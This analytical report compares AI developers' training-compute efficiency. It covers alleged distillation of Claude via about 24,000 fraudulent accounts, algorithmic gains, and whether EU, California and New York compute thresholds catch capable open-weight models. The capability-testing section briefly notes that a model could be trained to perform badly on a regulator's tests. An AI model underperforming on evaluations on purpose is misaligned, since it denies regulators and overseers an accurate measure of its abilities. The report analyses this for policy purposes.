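According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic gives much larger numbers and accuses more companies.

The table also converts exchanges into tokens at 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough guess that Ho takes from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects.

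| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
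| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 230 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 121 billion |

Most of these totals are far larger than the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers.

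The exchanges from March to July can't explain any of the compute ratios in the matched pairs, because the newest DeepSeek or Moonshot model in those pairs, Kimi K2.5, dates from January 2026. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February could have contributed to K2.5. DeepSeek's share of them was small, less than half the tokens it used for the Qwen students. DeepSeek might still have trained earlier models on other companies' outputs, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025.

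None of the three companies had replied publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* soon afterwards. The dispute grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

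Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public only 15 days before K3's launch, too short a time to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply, along with criticism from AI experts that the officials had given no evidence. Xian's argument is convincing for K3's main training run, but it doesn't rule out a short final stage that used Fable's answers, or the use of older Claude models. In its September account, Anthropic says the campaigns were aimed at its Opus models and describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai.

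On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's commerce ministry says the US government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the outcome because it supports export controls on chips. It argues that its rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which would mean that their progress doesn't show the controls have failed. Even if Anthropic's counts are all correct, they measure only how much text the companies collected, not how much their models gained from it.

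Other evidence is weaker. Analysts have compared the words that different models overuse, and the results might suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

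Interconnects argues from K3's results that distillation contributed little, because copying alone could hardly produce a model that close to the frontier. It made this judgement in July, before Anthropic published its larger counts. Moonshot would have needed capable engineers and its own reinforcement learning with or without distillation, so K3's quality doesn't show how much compute training on Claude's answers might have saved.

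### What it costs to go first

The leader also has to run experiments that its followers can skip, because it doesn't know in advance which ideas will work, while followers can start from the ones that did.

Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. The last column of the table uses their estimates to show each company's spending on other research compute per dollar spent on final runs.

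| Company | Final runs' share of research compute spending | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| MiniMax, leaving out its Hailuo video models | 12.2% | $7.20 |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai barely does. Even MiniMax's position depends on a guess that it spent about $18 million training one video model, Hailuo 02. The actual figure could be from $5 million to $51 million. The estimate without Hailuo is a lower limit, because Denain and Wu removed the video models' final runs but couldn't remove the experiments that led to them.

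Taken at face value, the figures suggest that followers save a modest amount. For each dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent $10.40 on research compute in total, 2.4 times as much as MiniMax ($4.40) but only 1.3 times as much as Z.ai. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the two followers clearly still did a lot of experimenting of their own.

This saving doesn't appear in the compute ratios. If DeepSeek learned from o1 that reasoning training works, it avoided some of OpenAI's exploratory work, but the compute estimate for o1 doesn't include that work.

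Going first can still make a final training run less efficient. Companies that trained models after GPT-4.5 could put more effort into reasoning from the start, as OpenAI itself did with GPT-5.

### The case that scarcity breeds invention

Chinese developers often give a different explanation for their efficiency. They say that because US export controls restrict their access to the best chips, they have had to find methods that need less compute. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute."

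The published techniques support part of this account. DeepSeek and Moonshot have described new methods in enough detail for others to use them, and some of those methods don't come from the closed leaders. Interconnects traces Kimi Delta Attention, the linear attention used in K3, to Gated Delta Networks, a late-2024 design that academic researchers did much to develop. Alibaba has adopted a related design, and Nvidia's recent models also mix different kinds of layers.

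American companies also learn from Chinese models. Gordon reports that the coding company Cursor used the Chinese model Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

Publishing a method, however, limits how long it gives its inventor an advantage. OpenAI can use a published DeepSeek technique in its next training run, while DeepSeek has to guess at OpenAI's unpublished ones. DeepSeek described V3's design in December 2024, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so OpenAI had time to adopt anything useful. V3's published methods are therefore a poor explanation for why GPT-5 took more compute than Kimi K2.5. They are a better explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute use, because Anthropic released that model only two months after DeepSeek's report and had less time to adopt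 them. Closed developers don't disclose enough for outsiders to tell which methods they adopted.

It's also unclear how scarce compute was. Interconnects reports hearing that Chinese developers get a meaningful amount of training compute by evading the export controls. They have also had fewer customers than American companies, which leaves more of their chips free for training. But researchers at Moonshot were shocked when Lambert joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class chips.

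### Kimi K3 and the shrinking lag

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the lead of closed models comes and goes in cycles. A leading company makes a breakthrough, then others work out what it did, copy it and catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this took in three periods. It gave each period its own benchmarks and scored models relative to the best result on each.

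| Period | Closed model that set the mark | Open-weight model that reached it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months (implied by the trend) |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves in each period. The trend is less regular if GPT-5.2 is the model to match in the latest period, since 6 months is well over half of 8.5. The trend also rests on only three periods, and the researchers chose the benchmarks for each. The lags don't directly measure efficiency, because a follower can catch up sooner by using more compute.

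Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Cloutier and colleagues say it may score higher than Fable 5 on their agent benchmarks, which would put it level with the newest closed model instead of one from months earlier. Their dates imply that Anthropic first released Fable in early June, about five weeks before K3. That gap is longer than Xian's 15 days but still too short to copy Fable's methods and train a model of K3's size. Moonshot must have reached a similar level on agentic tasks largely in parallel, though it could have used what it learned from earlier Claude and GPT models.

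SemiAnalysis's own staff still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because developers can train for public benchmarks. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 was about five months behind the frontier, which is within the range Cloutier and colleagues found for other recent models. By that measure, K3 fits the usual cycle of copying and catching up.

K3 is harder to reconcile with Ho's April forecast that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Three months later, K3 halved the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index. But Ho's argument was about companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and K3's disadvantage may have been smaller. Moonshot probably trained K3 with several times the compute it used for K2.5, so at least part of the gain came from scaling up.

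## How far effective compute can be compared across developers

A single compute multiplier for each developer would let analysts convert training FLOP into effective compute and compare developers directly. This would work only if each developer's methods saved the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and on every kind of test.

The MIT regression doesn't support the assumption that each company has a single efficiency multiplier. For major developers' models with below-median compute, Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that Alibaba is about 1,000 times as efficient as DeepSeek. For those with above-median compute, they imply that DeepSeek is about 6 times as efficient as Alibaba. Neither figure is precise, since each group has only 61 models, but such a large reversal is hard to reconcile with a single multiplier. OpenAI's efficiency also varied, with GPT-5 about 90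 times as compute-efficient as GPT-4.5.

### Gains from single components in small runs

Controlled runs help explain why multipliers vary. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested changes that developers made to language models between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

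| Component | Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling values between layers) | Moved from after each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules compared | below 1.05 |

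Multiplying the separately measured gains from every component except the optimiser predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted all those components together, they measured only 1.33 times, or 2.7 times by a different reading of the curves. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for, which would mean that testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

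The gains from two other changes grew with compute. One was the move to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient when it used about 1e15 FLOP and 29 times as efficient when it used about 3e16. The other was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3e22 FLOP and estimate a 3,360-fold total gain from all the changes they considered. They attribute 88 per cent of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

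That total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the trend would have to hold over about five more powers of ten. In the study's sensitivity test, changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25 per cent gave totals ranging from 485 to 35,860.

### From 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP

The division of compute between parameters and data shows how much a multiplier can change. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules, which produce these results:

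| Training FLOP | 2020 rule | 2022 rule | Multiplier of the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.9 |
| 1e23 | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 |
| 1e25 | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 117 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46 |

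If a developer measures the gain at 1e21 FLOP and assumes that it also applies at 1e25, it would estimate its effective compute at 1.9e25 FLOP. The formulas give 4.6e26, about 24 times as much. These figures assume that the 2022 formula for prediction error still holds at 1e25 FLOP.

These multipliers also apply only against a developer that follows the 2020 rule. The multiplier is 1 at every scale against a rival that follows the 2022 rule. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to dense Transformers. It stays constant because the researchers assume that using experts always gives a twofold gain over dense Transformers.

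That twofold figure is doubtful. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares it in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* with later estimates of 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP and 20-fold at 1e20, both of which rise with compute. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted gives a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 a multiplier of 5.5 over a dense model at 1e21 FLOP and 14 at 1e25, but only 1.9 and 2.6 over a model that selects one expert in eight.

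Some newer techniques may also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports compute multipliers that rise with scale, up to 1.55 at 1e20 FLOP, for methods that include starting a large model from the trained weights of a smaller one. Other gains could shrink with scale. Forethought cites research that found filtering training data helps small runs but hurts with enough compute.

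How an optimiser's advantage changes as models grow may depend on tuning. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimisers shrank with model size, whereas *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports steady gains when researchers adjust the learning rate and weight decay to the model's width. The compute multiplier for a new optimiser relied on extrapolating the older Adam optimiser's curve whenever the new one reached a lower error than any Adam run.

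### Multiplying the gains and comparing them with the ratios

A method that both developers used cancels out of their compute ratio, so most published methods probably can't explain that ratio. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 listed for V3, and Barnett thinks even this overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work. The components Gundlach and colleagues tested had also been public for years when DeepSeek trained V3.

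If two developers use the same method, its effect may not cancel out completely when their models are compared, if the method saves a larger share of compute in larger runs. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a model as sparse as Kimi K2 a multiplier about 30 per cent higher at GPT-5's estimated compute than at Kimi K2.5's.

Of the techniques with controlled measurements, only sparsity and, for K2.5, the Muon optimiser remain. Latent attention and 8-bit training save time or memory rather than FLOP, and Moonshot did not use Attention Residuals or Kimi Delta Attention in its main models until K3. The date-corrected compute ratio is 5.2 for the pair Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 4.9 for the pair GPT-5 and K2.5. The table shows these ratios divided by the product of the relevant gains.

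| Assumed design of the closed model | DeepSeek-R1: product of gains | Ratio left over | Kimi K2.5: product of gains | Ratio left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7 to 12 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 9 to 31 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Selects one expert in eight | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.1 to 3.5 | 1.9 to 6.2 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Same sparsity and optimiser as the open model | 1 | 5.2 | 1 | 4.9 |

The higher products depend on extrapolating the gain from sparsity to the models' full training compute. The first two rows for K2.5 also depend on the assumptions that it kept K2's design, that OpenAI used AdamW, and that Muon reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9.

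If the closed models were dense, sparsity alone would more than account for the ratios, and Anthropic and OpenAI must have had some other advantage that partly offset the effect of sparsity. OpenAI already had a very sparse design when it released GPT-5, so the lower rows seem more likely for that model. Those rows leave a factor of about 1 to 5 to be explained by differences in data, training on other models' outputs and errors in the compute estimates.

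Differences in data alone could be that large. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from a wider range of text. Closed developers don't publish their datasets, so outsiders can't run this test on GPT-5 and K2.5.

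The data gain can't simply be multiplied by the others. The two gains that Patel and Han measured multiply to 44-fold, but they estimate that changing both at once gives 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall for the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, measuring a 7.9-fold gain when the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold.

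The date correction also overlaps with the techniques, because the 6-fold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated already includes the spread of sparse models, better optimisers and better data. Dividing a ratio by that rate and then by the gain from sparsity removes some of the improvement twice. Without the date correction, the ratios are about 8 and 11, and the amounts left over rise in proportion.

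### Different tests give different multipliers

Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset, scored lower than those trained on the much smaller 2019 dataset. The Pile includes computer code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, which probably do little to help a model answer everyday questions in English. On a coding or legal benchmark, the models trained on the Pile might have scored higher.

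Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, in place of MMLU-Pro. The gain shared by all developers rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The gap between the more and less efficient models of the same developer (the 90th and 10th percentiles) rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers targeted mathematics.

Reasoning training makes the choice of test even more important. Ho and Berg estimated how much it is worth in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025):

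1. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. They divided that figure by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

On the science benchmark GPQA, o1 at its high setting performed as well as a version of GPT-4o with about 9 times the pre-training compute. Across the early reasoning models and benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, the gains ranged from 1- to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The figures for Anthropic assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which the company hasn't confirmed.

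For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain from reasoning was four times as large on a mathematics competition test as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and gains were very small on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photograph was taken. A developer that concentrates on reasoning could therefore look ten times as efficient as a rival on one benchmark and no better on another.

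Training accounts for only part of this gain. Ho and Berg attribute about half of it, on a logarithmic scale (a factor of about 3 for a tenfold gain), to the longer answers that Claude writes when it reasons. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The training gain may depend on scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some of the problems. Forethought considers this likely but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

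The gain from reasoning training should mostly cancel for the pairs in the table above, since all four models had it. It may not cancel between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Neither model writes out its reasoning at length, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1. If V3 gained a factor of 3 from this distillation and GPT-4.5 was dense, reasoning and sparsity together would account for a factor of 21 to 36. That would leave a factor of 3 to 5 of the date-corrected ratio of about 100 unexplained, or more if the two gains overlap. If GPT-4.5 was as sparse as V3, a factor of more than 30 would remain unexplained.

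### A range for a particular pair

The evidence supports comparing specific models on a specific test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3 to 7 times as much training compute as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 to reach a similar score on Epoch AI's May 2026 index, and GPT-5 took 1.6 to 8 times as much as Kimi K2.5. These ranges come from correcting for release dates at annual rates between 2-fold and MIRI's 60-fold.

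The compute estimates add much more uncertainty, enough that either ratio could really be 1, meaning no difference. Both comparisons use a broad index, so a test of mathematics or writing alone could give a different answer.

Neither ratio can be applied as a multiplier to the company's other models. Moonshot's apparent advantage over OpenAI with K2.5 can't be used to compare K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, because both companies had changed their methods and the size of their training runs by then. The model sizes for that later pair are guesses, so they don't even establish which company used its training compute more efficiently.

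## Training compute as a legal stand-in for capability

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models usually identify them by training compute. They count physical FLOP and do not adjust for better methods. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers face extra safety duties if a model took more than 1e25 FLOP to train. California's threshold is 1e26, and New York will use the same one from January 2027. DeepSeek-V3.2 is below all of these thresholds and Grok 4 is above them, although the two have nearly the same index score.

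Compute is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training, when a model's capability can't yet be tested. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies allocate chips before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will exceed the compute threshold. The Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

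Large training runs are also hard to hide. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs $105 million to $210 million. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 would need only about 1,200 such chips for the same period, so training runs become easier to hide as developers become more efficient.

Models trained with more compute are more capable only on average. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all their models, and 45 per cent among major developers' models. Since two models from the same company can differ 40-fold in compute efficiency, the weaker of two models can easily be the one above a legal compute threshold.

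### The thresholds as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, keeps the original threshold.

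The compute threshold matters particularly to open-weight developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

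The California law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In November 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still described SB 53 as the state's main law on frontier developers. California has since passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

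New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended law copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

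### What goes into the count

The American laws define the count in a sentence, while the Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, go into detail.

| Type of compute | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded text | Not mentioned |
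| Generating synthetic data that is public | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic answers and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. The developer could exclude this compute by publishing the data.

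These rules capture very little of what a model gains from a stronger teacher. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating the roughly 1.5 trillion tokens that Alibaba allegedly collected would have taken about 3e23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the EU threshold. The compute used to train Claude, which produced the capabilities worth copying, doesn't count towards the student model's total.

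The guidelines let developers of some dense models estimate training compute by putting total parameters into the 6ND formula. Other developers should count the operations that training actually performs. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, this means using only the active parameters. The dense formula would wrongly put V3 well above the EU threshold.

The Commission treats everything a developer later does to a model as part of the same model. DeepSeek built R1 and V3.2 on V3, but V3's training compute plus the extra compute for both is only about 5e24 FLOP, half the threshold.

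DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a closer case. Its main training run took about 9.7e24 FLOP, so the compute needed to generate 3 trillion tokens of private training data would be enough to put it above the threshold. Attention and reinforcement learning add more, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent in a developer's estimate, which is ten times the gap between the main run and the threshold.

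A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Kimi K3 was trained with 2e25 FLOP, which is a guess, the threshold would be about 7e24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for all of V3.2. Almost anyone could therefore make K3 more capable without taking on those duties.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the law, defined frontier models to include those distilled from another frontier model if their own training compute cost more than $5 million. It would still have missed most developers that train efficiently, because its duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. DeepSeek's main run for V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $4 million to $8 million,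 so V3 might not have met even the $5 million test. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole definition and dropped the distillation clause.

### Capable models missed and weaker models caught

The table applies the thresholds to the eight matched pairs using Epoch AI's compute estimates, regardless of when the laws took effect.

| Closed model | Lines it exceeds | Open-weight model with a similar score | Lines it exceeds |
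|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | EU and US states | DeepSeek-V3.2 | None |
| GPT-4.5 | EU and US states | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | None |
| Grok 3 | EU and US states | DeepSeek-R1 | None |
| GPT-5 | EU | Kimi K2.5 | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | EU | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | None |
| GPT-4 | EU | Qwen2-72B | None |
| Qwen3-Max | EU | Qwen3-235B | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EU | Llama 3.1 405B | EU |

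All eight closed models exceed the EU threshold, but only one of the eight open-weight models with similar scores does. If the aim is to treat equally capable models alike, the threshold fails in seven of eight cases. It is uncertain which side of the thresholds some closed models fall on. Grok 4 would exceed the EU threshold even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but it would fall below the American threshold if the estimate were more than five times too high.

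Some models above the thresholds are also weaker than some below them. GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it, although DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher, a gap that would ordinarily take about a hundred times as much compute. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 exceed the threshold in the American laws, while GPT-5, which scores more than 10 points higher than either, does not. However, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, and GPT-5 would cross the threshold if the true figure were just 1.5 times as high.

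The EU lets a developer seek an exception by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safety measures have made a capable model harmless. California's definition has no comparable exception, though the duties it triggers are lighter.

Whether it was a mistake to leave out DeepSeek-V3.2 depends on the law's purpose. The Commission says that "high-impact" is relative to the most advanced models of the day, rather than a fixed level of capability. V3.2 was 7 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro when DeepSeek released it, so by that standard the EU may have been right to exclude it. California's legislature likewise wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it accepted that their models might eventually pose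 catastrophic risks and require another law.

A relative standard makes less sense if the aim is to stop models from helping people build weapons or attack computer networks, because a model that can help with either doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one.

### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. If so, a fixed threshold should miss a growing number of capable models each year.

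DeepSeek's 2025 models fit that prediction, and so does later work on less capable models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and didn't want regulators to use it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs. They proposed it as an early, inexpensive filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Under this approach, missing a capable model is more serious than catching a weak one, because the later examination can clear the weak model but nobody examines the one that was missed.

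The compute threshold would still be useful if the first models to reach a new level of capability usually exceeded it. Regulators could then learn about a danger from the large models before efficient ones caught up. The MIT study supports this to some extent, since it attributes most of the performance of top models to compute. In early 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, which would give regulators some warning. But testing Grok 4 puts no obligation on DeepSeek, so the warning helps only if regulators can act before an equally capable open-weight model comes out.

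Kimi K3 gives some support to both defenders and critics of compute thresholds. It was trained with about 2e25 FLOP, which probably puts it above the EU threshold, as those who defend compute as a first filter would hope. But that is only a fifth of California's threshold, even though Kimi K3 scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. The EU's lower threshold would catch the strongest open-weight models of 2026, while California's would probably miss them.

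### Moving the line

Lowering the threshold each year could keep it at a constant level of capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, a line of 1e25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4.6e22 after three years:

1e25 / 6³ ≈ 4.6e22

That is below the 1e23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Such a large cut seems plausible, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released less than two and a half years after GPT-4, scored about 11 points higher and took only 5.5e23 FLOP to train.

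A threshold that low would cover many harmless models along with the efficient ones. Regulators also don't know how fast to lower it. After three years, dividing it by 2 each year gives 1.3e24 FLOP, while dividing it by 20 each year gives 1.3e21, which is 1,000 times lower.

A law that targets only the most advanced models needs a compute threshold that rises over time, because developers keep using more compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to this. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets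 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold rather than lower it to cover DeepSeek. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether developers can know before training that they will be, and these criteria favour compute over most alternatives.

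### Testing capability directly

Regulators could instead measure what a model can do, and would then treat DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 alike. The AI Act already allows capability-based classification, since a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a systemic risk regardless of its training compute.

Test results are available only after training. The Commission lets developers submit forecast scores earlier, based on how performance grows with scale, but these forecasts again rely on compute, which testing was supposed to avoid.

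Scores are also too uncertain for a sharp legal boundary. If lawmakers set a line at 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek-V3.2 could fall on either side of it, since the 90 per cent interval for its score runs from 143.3 to 152.5. The score depends partly on how long testers let the model reason. Developers currently want high scores, but a legal threshold would give those just above it a reason to aim lower. A developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests, and someone who downloaded the weights might be able to undo that training.

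Tests of specific dangerous abilities fit the purpose better than a general index, but no single test covers all the risks. K3's weak results on writing exploits, for example, don't show how capable it is with biological weapons.

### Regulating companies

A company's revenue or spending is easier to check than its models' capabilities, and it doesn't change when one training run becomes more efficient. California and New York both use revenue, but only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. To count as a frontier developer, a company must first train a model with more than 1e26 FLOP. Alibaba's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, but Qwen3-235B doesn't bring it under either law because the model was trained with too little compute.

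Lawmakers could drop the compute requirement and regulate any company that develops general-purpose models and has revenue above a set threshold. That would cover all of Alibaba's models, including those that pose little risk. It would do less about small companies with capable models, which are the main concern when training becomes cheap. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also cover many companies that never train anything near the frontier.

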